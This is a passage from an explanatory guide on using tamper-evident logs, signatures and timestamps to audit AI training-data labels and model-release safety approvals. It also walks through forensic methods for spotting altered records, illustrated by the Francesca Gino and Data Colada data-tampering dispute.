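If a vendor deleted 40 wrong answers to gold items to raise its score, it couldn't produce a valid consistency proof afterwards, and that failure would expose the deletion. This works only if the labels entered the log and a digest reached the requester before the deletion.

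Neither kind of proof shows that an auditor has seen every entry of a particular kind, such as every sign-off in which a reviewer objected. Crosby and Wallach solve this by adding flags to the tree. Each objection is flagged, and so is each pair with a flagged branch. The hashes cover the flags. The custodian can then hand over all the objections and replace each unflagged branch with a single hash, and the auditor can check that no flagged branch is missing. The check relies on someone flagging each objection correctly when it enters the log.

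### Different logs for different people

A custodian can keep two logs and show each to a different person. For example, a vendor might show the requester a log in which 500 labels passed review, and an outside auditor one in which the same labels failed and the vendor discarded them. Both logs can have valid inclusion and consistency proofs. Laurie and colleagues warn that a log's operator can evade their auditing methods this way, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

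The requester and auditor can check whether the vendor has shown them different records by comparing their signed roots. Two roots for the same number of entries should be identical, and if the numbers differ, the vendor should be able to supply a consistency proof. Computer scientists call this exchange gossip. The specification by Laurie and colleagues does not cover it, so a company that adopts only the specification still has to arrange it. A simpler option is to publish each root in one place that everyone checks.

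Someone also has to check the records. Crosby and Wallach stress that a custodian who knows nobody will ever audit a particular digest can freely tamper with the entries it covers. Random checks can be enough. If an auditor checks a random 10% of digests and a vendor has tampered with the entries behind 30 of them, the auditor has about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of missing all 30.

### What a digital signature adds

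Anyone can calculate a hash, so a hash doesn't identify who made it. To create a digital signature, the signer's software combines a secret private key with the document. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that this private key signed exactly this document. A signature copied onto another document fails this check. A vendor that signs every root can't credibly deny later that it issued one of them.

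Checking a digital signature shows which private key produced it, and therefore that the signer had access to that key. It can't show whether the signer read the report or made the judgment themselves. If the BF Borgers employee who allegedly signed as three people had held a private key for each, all three signatures would have passed the check.

A company can make signing keys harder to share by keeping each one on a device that it can't be copied from, and by requiring a touch or fingerprint for every signature. AI agents need their own keys as well as their own accounts. These measures stop a script from signing 200 approvals overnight in someone's name, but a reviewer can still hand over the device or touch it whenever an assistant asks.

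Old signing keys can also be used to backdate approvals. Suppose a reviewer leaves the company on 31 May and the company cancels her key. In July, someone who kept a copy signs an approval and dates it 14 May. The signature is mathematically valid, and the forger typed the date. A timestamp on the signature itself would distinguish a genuine approval from this forgery because, as Pinkas (2003) explains in *Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities*, it proves that the signature existed while the signer's certificate was still valid.

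### One label, from assignment to training

In this invented example, a separate company runs the labelling tool and its log. The requester and vendor send their own signed entries to the log.

| When | What goes into the log | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Assignment 0041739, with a hash of the prompt and both answers | Requester |
| 09:12 | An annotator's account opened the assignment | Tool company |
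| 09:16 | A hash of the choice, justification and worker number | Tool company |
| 11:30 | The vendor's reviewer accepted the label | Vendor |
| Before training | A hash of the dataset manifest | Requester |

Every hour, the tool company signs the root and sends it to the requester, the vendor and a time-stamping authority. The requester and vendor usually have opposing interests over payment, so each has a reason to keep its copy. But both may want to hide bad labels from a customer or regulator, which is why an outside authority also timestamps the root.

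The vendor delivers its file with an inclusion proof for each label. For 10,000 labels in a log of about a million entries, the proofs take up 6.4 MB. If the vendor changes the choice from B to A before delivery, the label won't match the hash from 09:16. If the vendor adds 250 labels at the end of the project, the log will either lack them or show that they arrived late.

A labelling tool could also give annotators evidence of their work by returning a signed receipt for every label. Certificate Transparency logs do something similar. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period. An annotator who isn't paid because their work disappeared could use the receipt to demand proof that the label is in the log.

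### One approval, from test plan to release

A developer's log for a model release might contain these entries. They use the earlier invented example of a reviewer who signed off test run 318.

| When | What goes into the log | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | The planned tests and the result that each must reach | Safety team |
| 13 May | Hashes of the model file and the results of run 318 | Test server |
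| 14 May, 15:40 | The reviewer opened this version of the report | Document system |
| 14 May, 16:02 | The signed decision, with hashes of the model, report and results | Reviewer |
| 20 May | The release, with the hash of the released model | Release system |

The developer owns all of these systems, so the digest matters more here than it does for a label. The log should send a signed root every hour to the board's safety committee, the outside auditor and a time-stamping authority. If an executive later replaces a refusal with an approval, the old roots won't match the altered log. An executive who changes their mind should add a new entry with its own timestamp, so that the refusal stays visible.

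The log also preserves the model hashes from 13, 14 and 20 May, which an auditor can compare. It records that the reviewer signed 22 minutes after opening the report.

### What it costs

Crosby and Wallach tested their prototype on an ordinary computer of the time. Using one processor core, it added and signed 1,750 events a second. Signing took 83% of the processing time, and without it the rate rose to 10,500 a second. With signing, the prototype could have logged 10,000 labels in about six seconds, and Nvidia's preference dataset, which has roughly 200,000 labels at most, in about two minutes.

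The prototype also needed little storage. Its 80 million events took up 14.0 GB, and the tree added 13.6 GB, or 170 bytes per event. A new system would need somewhat more because 32-byte hashes are now common, while the prototype used 20-byte hashes. These figures are for a general computer log and exclude the larger costs of connecting several companies' software and paying someone to check the digests.

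Developers can base such a log on existing work. The IETF, which publishes internet standards, has a project called SCITT that applies the idea to supply chains. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a general system for making signed statements transparent. A vendor's statement that it reviewed a batch of labels seems to fit this system.

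IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* lists the architecture as a proposed standard from June 2026. It also lists a document on how software should communicate with such logs, which was still with the editors, and an individual's draft on receipts for agent sessions. The receipts draft is only a proposal, because individuals can submit drafts without the IETF's endorsement.

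### False entries

A sound log can contain false records. If an annotator clicks without reading, the entry will still have the correct time, a valid signature and a valid inclusion proof. An invented label that entered the log on time has the same proofs as a genuine one, so the proofs provide no evidence about whether anyone made the judgment. Buyers may see "verified" next to such a label and check it less carefully.

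A tamper-evident log forces a forger to act early. Without one, a vendor can wait until the requester complains and then invent 250 sessions to match 250 labels. With hourly digests, the vendor has to invent them during the project, at believable times, before it knows what the requester will examine. This makes forgery after the fact much harder, but does little against a script that has a chatbot label items all day.

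The people named in the records can also help find false entries. Laurie and colleagues note that certificate logs don't detect bad certificates, so website owners have to look for them. Similarly, annotators could get a list of the labels logged under their worker number, and reviewers could get a message whenever a sign-off appears in their name. Anyone whose identity a vendor had misused could then object.

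### Events that nobody logs

A log can't show events that nobody recorded in it, such as a conversation in a corridor or a failed test run on a private computer. Certificate Transparency addresses missing entries with a plan for browsers eventually to reject any certificate that isn't in a log, which would force the companies that issue certificates to log all of them. Similarly, training software could reject labels without an inclusion proof, and publishing software could block the release of any model without a logged approval.

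This works for records that somebody needs, such as the approval a developer must have to release its model, but nobody needs proof of a failed test. The plan logged on 1 May is meant to cover failed tests. If it lists 40 tests and the log contains results for 37, the auditor can ask about the other three. Numbering every run on the test server would also reveal whether the team ran one test six times and reported only the success. Neither measure helps if the team runs a dangerous test elsewhere and never puts it in the plan.

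### Deleting personal data

Annotators may have a legal right to ask a company to delete data about them, which seems incompatible with a log that nobody can alter. Companies usually resolve this by keeping the records in an ordinary database and putting only their hashes in the log. They can then delete a record and leave its hash, so every other proof still works.

People can guess what a plain hash covers, as they can with a hashed email address. If the hash covers an assignment number, one of 1,000 worker numbers and a choice between A and B, someone who knows the assignment needs only 2,000 guesses to find out who chose what. A salted commitment prevents this by adding a long random number, the salt, to the record before hashing:

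commitment = H(salt ‖ record)

The company stores the salt with the record and shows both to an auditor who needs to check the label. The company can't substitute a different label later, because it would have to find another record and salt with the same hash. When the annotator asks for deletion, the company erases both the record and the salt, and guessing the record from the hash becomes practically impossible.

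Deleting the record and its salt but keeping the commitment only partly meets the privacy request. Every auditor or vendor with a copy of the salt has to erase it too, and a regulator might still regard the remaining commitment as personal data. Deletion also weakens the evidence, since nobody can check a label whose record is gone. A vendor could use privacy as an excuse to destroy fabricated labels. Each deletion should therefore have its own log entry with a reason, and an auditor should ask questions if most of the deleted labels come from one disputed batch.

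Routine deletion of old records is easier to check. Crosby and Wallach describe a method in which the custodian deletes every event that falls outside an agreed rule, such as a retention period, and proves that it deleted nothing else. In one test, they kept only the events from a single computer and removed 98% of the log. The custodian can no longer produce proofs for digests from a deleted part of the log, so auditors must finish checking those digests before the deletion date.

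## Investigating when no tamper-evident record exists

Many investigators will have only ordinary records, such as database tables, spreadsheets and emails, that someone could have edited after the fact. They have to check whether the records match and whether someone rewrote them to match. If one vendor keeps all the records, they don't corroborate each other.

### How much a match is worth

In this invented example, a requester thinks there is a 10% chance that a vendor fabricated a batch of labels. The requester then finds that the vendor's session logs match the labels. If nobody can alter the logs, a match might have a probability of 0.95 for a genuine batch (outages account for the rest) and 0.05 for a fabricated one. The chance of fabrication after the match is

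(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.6%

A vendor that can rewrite its logs will usually make them match. If a fabricated batch then has a 0.90 probability of matching, the result is

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 9.5%

The requester initially put the chance of fabrication at 10%, and matching logs barely change that estimate. The same assumptions can be used to calculate the chance of fabrication when the logs don't match.

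| What the requester finds | Nobody can alter the logs | The vendor can rewrite the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Logs match the labels | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| Logs don't match | 68% | 18% |

More records from the same vendor barely help, because someone who rewrites one log will probably rewrite the others. Even if the requester wrongly treated three matching logs as independent, the chance would fall only to 8.6%. One matching record from a payment company that the vendor can't influence would lower it to about 0.6%.

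An ordinary mismatch is also weaker evidence when the vendor can rewrite its logs, because a careful forger will have removed most mismatches and outages will cause many of those that remain. A contradiction with hardly any innocent explanation is still strong evidence. Suppose a session log shows a worker labelling items on 4 April, but the payment company's records show that the vendor first registered that worker number on 9 May. If such a contradiction appears in one fabricated batch in ten and one genuine batch in 1,000, finding one raises the chance of fabrication from 10% to about 92%.

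Without a tamper-evident record, a contradiction between records can still prove fabrication, but matching records can't clear anyone of suspicion, because a forger can produce as many of them as they like. An investigator therefore has to look for the forger's mistakes.

### Evidence that can survive

Copies held by outsiders are the most useful evidence because the suspected party can't change them. The leaked Delve drafts are one example. Emailed files can also last a long time. In 2026, Data Colada, a blog that investigates suspicious research data, used three spreadsheets that a researcher had emailed to a PhD student in 2006.

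| Evidence | A telling contradiction | A common innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment company's records | Nobody received money for 250 labels | The vendor pays by the hour |
| Client's copy of a delivered file | The vendor's current file contains different choices | The vendor corrected errors and told the client |
| Email server | The attachment differs from the file now in the folder | Someone sent a draft |
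| Backup | A May backup lacks labels dated April | The backup failed or left out a table |
| Database row numbers | Rows dated March have numbers issued in June | Someone imported old work in June |
| File metadata | A report dated 14 May has a creation date of 3 July | Someone saved it under a new name |
| Version history | The result changed after the release | Someone fixed a typing error |

Many databases number rows in the order they were added. Suppose rows added on 14 March have numbers around 51,000, but 250 labels with that date are numbered from 88,401 to 88,650, among rows from 2 June. Someone probably added them in June. The labels may have come from annotators who worked offline, in which case the server should have a record of the uploads.

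Gaps in the row numbers can reveal deletions, though a database may also skip a number when it fails to save a row. Failed saves usually leave scattered gaps, so a block of 40 missing numbers among an annotator's gold items is worth investigating, starting with an old backup that might contain the rows. An unbroken sequence doesn't rule out deletions, because a vendor can copy the remaining rows into a new table and renumber them.

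Version history has a similar weakness, because copying a document's text into a new file leaves the old edits behind. If an approval has no history before July, the investigator may be looking at a copy. They may find the original by asking for every file with similar text, including files in the deleted-items folder.

### The order of formulas in a spreadsheet

A dispute in psychology shows how much investigators can learn from a file's hidden data, and where such data fall short. Francesca Gino, then a professor at Harvard Business School, co-wrote a 2012 paper reporting that people cheat less when they sign an honesty pledge at the top of a form than at the bottom. In June 2023, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, who write the blog Data Colada, alleged that someone had tampered with the data from the paper's first study. Gino denies this.

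Uri, Joe and Leif (2023), in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, examined a spreadsheet of results from 101 participants that had been public since 2020. The participants were in three groups, who signed at the top, signed at the bottom or didn't sign. The rows seemed to be sorted by group and then by participant number, except for eight. Number 49 appeared twice with the same personal details, and six neighbouring rows were out of order. The bloggers knew of no way to sort the data that would produce this order. All eight rows had some of the most extreme values in their groups, in the direction that the original study predicted.

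They then looked inside the Excel file, which is a compressed bundle of smaller files. One of these, calcChain, lists the formulas in the order Excel calculates them. If someone types out the seven times table and drags the line for 6 × 7 to the bottom, Excel still calculates it between 5 × 7 and 7 × 7, so the list can preserve a row's old position. For the six out-of-order rows, it gave the following.

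| Participant | Group in the published file | Position in Excel's list | Likely earlier group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Signed at the bottom | Between participants 3 and 10 | Didn't sign |
| 12 | Signed at the top | Between 8 and 13 | Signed at the bottom |
| 51 and 52 | One top, one bottom | Between 50 and 53 | Didn't sign |
| 91 | Signed at the bottom | Between 90 and 92 | Signed at the bottom |
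| 101 | Signed at the top | Just before a row in the group that didn't sign | Probably didn't sign |

Uri and colleagues concluded that someone had moved participants between groups by hand to produce the result. They acknowledged that participant 91's move couldn't have affected the result, because the participant stayed in the same group. They also acknowledged that they couldn't explain every odd pattern in the list.

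### Gino's reply

In *Refutation of Data Colada Claims about the 2012 PNAS Paper*, Gino argues that calcChain can't support this conclusion. She writes that Excel can reorder the list by itself to speed up calculation, and that sorting the data or dragging a formula down a column can also reorder it. Copying and pasting a row, however, leaves no trace.

By her count, 67 of the 101 rows had at least one formula out of order. These were six of the ten rows she considers irregular (60%) and 61 of the other 91 (67%). Out-of-order formulas were slightly more common in the other rows, so finding one is not evidence of tampering on its own.

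The bloggers' argument is stronger than that, because it depends on where the formulas appear in the list. For five of the six rows, the formulas appear exactly where the participant's number belongs. Gino suggests that assistants typed in the results from stacks of paper and that a few sheets were out of order. This could explain the order of the rows, but not why Excel would calculate participant 7 between participants 3 and 10. Testing many ordinary spreadsheets could show how often such a fit occurs by chance.

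Her point about copying and pasting also limits how much the method can help a defendant. If some moves leave no trace, a perfectly ordered list doesn't show that nobody moved any rows. Even a convincing trace doesn't identify who moved the rows.

### What earlier copies added

Harvard had a version of the data that the bloggers lacked, from the research assistant who had helped with the study. A forensic firm compared it with the published file, and the findings became public as exhibits in Gino's lawsuit against Harvard and the bloggers. *Exhibits 3, 4, and 5* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023) reports that the firm could match 90 of the 101 published rows by participant number and group. All eight participant numbers that the bloggers had flagged were among the 11 rows it couldn't match. Eight rows picked at random from the 101 would all be among those 11 about once in a billion attempts.

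The earlier copy also settled a smaller dispute about a second duplicate ID, participant 13. Gino had accused the bloggers of ignoring it because it didn't suit them. They replied that the two rows had different personal details and looked like an innocent typing error. The assistant's file contained two participants numbered 13 but only one numbered 49, so the duplicate 13 was there from the start and the duplicate 49 appeared later.

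The firm found far more changes than the hidden data had revealed. According to the exhibits, 52% of the responses contained entries that someone had modified without apparent cause. Data Colada had warned that, without the originals, it could find only changes where the tamperer had slipped up. Likewise, if an investigator finds 40 false labels because someone forgot to change their timestamps, the rest of the batch may contain false labels with altered timestamps.

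Removing the known false records doesn't necessarily repair the data either. Gino argues that she had no motive, because the study's findings hold even without the ten irregular rows. Uri and colleagues use a die to explain the problem. If a cheat changes every six to a one and an honest analyst deletes all the altered rolls, only genuine rolls from one to five remain, and their average is 3 instead of 3.5. Similarly, if a vendor reversed the labels on answers it wanted to promote, deleting those labels would still leave the data biased. The requester needs to recover or replace the original judgments.

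### When both sides claim to have the original

An earlier copy is useful only if it is genuine, and the accused may say that someone altered that copy instead. For a later paper, from 2020, the published file differed from the data on the survey platform in 168 rows. Gino suggested that someone with access to her account might have changed the data on the platform.

*Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered* (Joe Simmons, 2024) compares a published file with the platform's copy to see which made sense. Participants had rated how dirty or impure a networking event made them feel, and had also described it in a few words. For one participant who wrote "dirty", the platform's copy had the highest rating for feeling dirty and the published file had the lowest. Across the 104 rows where these ratings differed, worse ratings went with more negative words in the platform's copy,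 while the published file had the opposite pattern. This makes it much easier to believe that someone changed the ratings in the published file and forgot to change the words.

Simmons was a defendant in Gino's lawsuit when he wrote this, but he published the data so that others could repeat the comparison. The method suits preference labels with written justifications. If two files disagree on whether an annotator preferred answer A or B, and the annotator wrote "A gets the date right", the file that records A is probably the original. The text also helps to match rows between files. The platform's copy had no participant numbers, but each person's short essay was distinctive enough to identify them. Long justifications could do the same after a vendor renumbers its labels.

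Dates can also help, though a computer often stores more than one for the same file. In October 2023, Gino wrote that she had found the correct dataset for the signing study and that Harvard had used the wrong one. Harvard alleges that she fabricated the file. *Metadata Falsificada* (Simonsohn, 2026) describes the report of Harvard's forensic expert, who had copies of her work laptop from 2021 and 2024. The disputed file was only on the 2024 copy. The 2021 copy had a file with the same name in the same folder, but with different contents.

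Excel's record showed that the disputed file was last saved on 23 September 2023, but the laptop's operating system gave the date as 17 July 2010. Saving a file updates both dates, and copying it afterwards can only make the operating system's date later, so Simonsohn argues that an earlier operating system date shouldn't occur naturally. The expert concluded that someone had backdated the file. The laptop's activity log also showed that someone connected a USB drive on 23 September 2023 and copied the file over the existing one 18 seconds later.

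The expert got another timeline from old emails. The assistant sent Gino the original data on a Friday afternoon in July 2010, and Gino saved the file on Saturday evening. Less than 22 hours later, she emailed her co-authors results from a version with three extra participants and many changed values. Nine days later, the assistant happened to send the original values again in a file with other data. Simonsohn argues that nobody but Gino had time to make the changes.

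In a sworn statement, Gino denied that she or anyone acting for her had created a backdated file or destroyed evidence. She said the disputed file was genuine and that she had found it among materials from her former office. Experts can also disagree about file dates. Gino says Harvard's finding on the 2020 paper relied on a timeline that both sides' forensic experts disagreed with (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

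### The outcome so far

The business school's investigation found Gino responsible for research misconduct and recommended firing her, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Business School Investigation Report Recommended Firing Francesca Gino*. Journals retracted all four papers the bloggers had reported, and Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025.

A judge dismissed Gino's claims against the bloggers in 2024. On 2 November 2026, he ruled for Harvard on all eight of her claims against it, but emphasised that this ruling didn't determine whether she had committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). Later that month, Gino asked him to reconsider one claim, for breach of contract. At the end of November, the court had not decided Harvard's counterclaim about the disputed file or Harvard's request for sanctions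 over alleged destruction of evidence.

The evidence that someone altered the data is strong, mainly because of the earlier copies. The formula order alone would have left the dispute much more open. Who altered the data is a separate question, and the evidence on it comes mostly from Harvard's investigators and from people Gino sued.

### Preserving and comparing the evidence

An investigation of labels or sign-offs should begin before the suspected party has a reason to alter or delete evidence. A sensible order of work follows.

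1. **Stop deletion.** The company switches off automatic deletion of logs, messages and backups, and asks the vendor in writing to do the same. It also removes the suspected people's ability to edit the relevant files.
2. **Copy and hash everything.** Someone outside the disputed team copies whole databases and disks, not just exported tables, because an export may leave out row numbers, deleted files and edit histories. They record who made each copy and when, and send the hashes to an outside lawyer or a time-stamping authority.
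3. **Get outside copies.** The investigator asks payment companies, clients, email providers and subcontractors directly, not through the vendor.
4. **Compare.** The investigator lists the differences between copies and looks for an innocent explanation of each one.
5. **Interview.** The investigator asks people what happened before showing them the records, then shows them the contradictions and gives them time to reply.

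Investigators should work on a duplicate and leave the first copy unchanged. If the software saves automatically, opening a spreadsheet can change the file and replace its last-saved date with the date the investigator opened it.

Writing down predictions before opening an outside copy also helps. For another of Gino's papers, Data Colada told Harvard which survey file to get, which cells to check and what values it would find if Data Colada was right. A correct prediction of this kind is much better evidence than a pattern someone notices after seeing both files. But the published exhibits didn't include the variable in question, so Data Colada couldn't find out whether it had been right.

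Interviews come last because someone who learns of a contradiction too early may create a record to explain it. But people forget over time, and an innocent person might explain in five minutes what would otherwise take a week of comparing records. If the investigator has already secured copies of the records, a short early conversation does little harm.

A hash can only show whether a record has changed since the hash was made. If a vendor invented session logs in March and an investigator hashes them in July, the hash won't reveal that they were invented. Putting them into a hash chain wouldn't help either. Harvard's 2021 copy of the laptop couldn't establish what had happened to the files in the previous 11 years, but it made a replacement in 2023 visible. Even a late copy is worth making, because the people under investigation may still change the records.

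Some original records will no longer exist. Gino says her participants filled in paper forms that no longer exist, and that researchers normally discard paper records after three years. An investigator who finds that a vendor deleted its session logs should check when it deleted them and how long it usually keeps them. Routine deletion under an old policy is little evidence of fabrication. If the vendor shortened the retention period a week after the requester complained, the investigator should find out why.

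### How many labels could be false

An investigation may end with many labels that nobody can prove genuine or false. The requester can still calculate the lowest and highest possible share of invented labels. Suppose that, in a batch of 10,000, outside records confirm that work took place for 6,200 labels and contradict another 300. No outside record covers the other 3,500. If all of those are genuine, the false share is

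300 / 10,000 = 3%

If all of them are false, it is

(300 + 3,500) / 10,000 = 38%

The share of false labels is between 3% and 38%, depending on how many of the unresolved labels are false. Of the 6,500 labels with outside records, 300, or 4.6%, were false, but that rate may not apply to the unresolved labels. Their rate could be much higher, because a vendor that invents labels has an incentive to do so where nobody else keeps records.

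The range covers only labels recorded without any labelling work, so it excludes careless labels and those made by a chatbot. The usual sample-size formula can help determine how many of the unresolved labels to check further. Relabelling them would measure their quality but wouldn't show whether the vendor invented them.

A requester may not need a narrower range. It can train one reward model with the 3,500 labels and one without, then compare how the two models score a trusted test set. If they perform about equally well, the requester can leave the labels out with little loss in performance. If the model trained with the labels does better, the labels may be useful, but a chatbot could still have produced them.

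### Deciding what to do with unresolved records

The requester can keep doubtful labels out of training while it investigates, but if it needs the batch, it has to choose between accepting the risk and paying for new labels. Suppose that replacing a batch costs $500, and that training on a fabricated one would later cost $20,000 to put right. With logs that nobody can alter, a match leaves a 0.6% chance of fabrication, and the expected loss is

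0.006 × $20,000 = $120

With logs that the vendor can rewrite, it is

0.095 × $20,000 = $1,900

The requester should keep the batch in the first case and replace it in the second, even though the logs match in both. The replacement labels should come from a different vendor, or at least from annotators whose sessions the requester records itself.

A safety review that can't be verified is usually worth repeating, since the extra work is small compared with the harm a dangerous model could do if released. The new reviewer should receive the same model file and underlying test results, but not the earlier conclusion, which could influence their own. If the test results are also in doubt, someone has to run the tests again. If the model is already public, the developer may have to restrict its riskiest features until the review is finished.

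A successful second review is a good reason to keep the model available, but it can't show that the first review took place. The developer should record the second review under its real date and leave the original approval marked as unconfirmed. Otherwise, the developer would create another backdated record.

### Treating accused people fairly

Setting aside a label requires much weaker evidence than punishing someone. A 9.5% chance of fabrication justified replacing the batch in the example, but anyone who accused the vendor on that basis would probably be wrong. According to Gino's lawyers, Harvard's rules require "clear and convincing evidence" for a finding of research misconduct. A company could require similarly strong evidence before banning an annotator or dismissing a reviewer, but use a much lower standard to decide which labels to train on.

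Records that a vendor can rewrite are also weak evidence against its annotators. A vendor under suspicion could change a log so that one worker appears to have clicked through 400 items in an hour, and the worker would have no copy of the original. Before blaming the worker, an investigator needs evidence the vendor doesn't control, such as the requester's server log or the worker's own receipts and messages.

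The accused should see the evidence and have a chance to answer it before anyone decides. Data Colada usually asks researchers for comments before publishing, but didn't ask Gino, partly because it presumed that Harvard had already checked the claims. In her later reply, she pointed out that two-thirds of the rows had formulas out of order, which readers of the first post couldn't have known. An annotator might similarly know that the labelling tool kept crashing all afternoon.

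A labelling company does better to settle its investigation procedure before it has a suspect. Harvard revised its misconduct policy as it began to examine Gino's research. The judge wrote that the circumstances and timing "merit scrutiny", although he found no proof that the university had aimed the change at her. A company that writes its rules during an investigation invites the complaint that it aimed them at the suspect.

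Old cases need extra care because innocent people lose their records too. Harvard's policy generally limits investigations to alleged misconduct from the past six years. Harvard treated Gino's papers from 2012, 2014 and 2015 as recent enough because she had cited them within that period, which she disputes. Few annotators will have kept anything from a project that ended two years ago, and a reviewer may have lost access to her notes when she left the company. If neither can prove that the work took place, the company should record the matter as unresolved, pay the annotator for any labels it can't show were faked, and tell the reviewer that it hasn't found her sign-off to be false.
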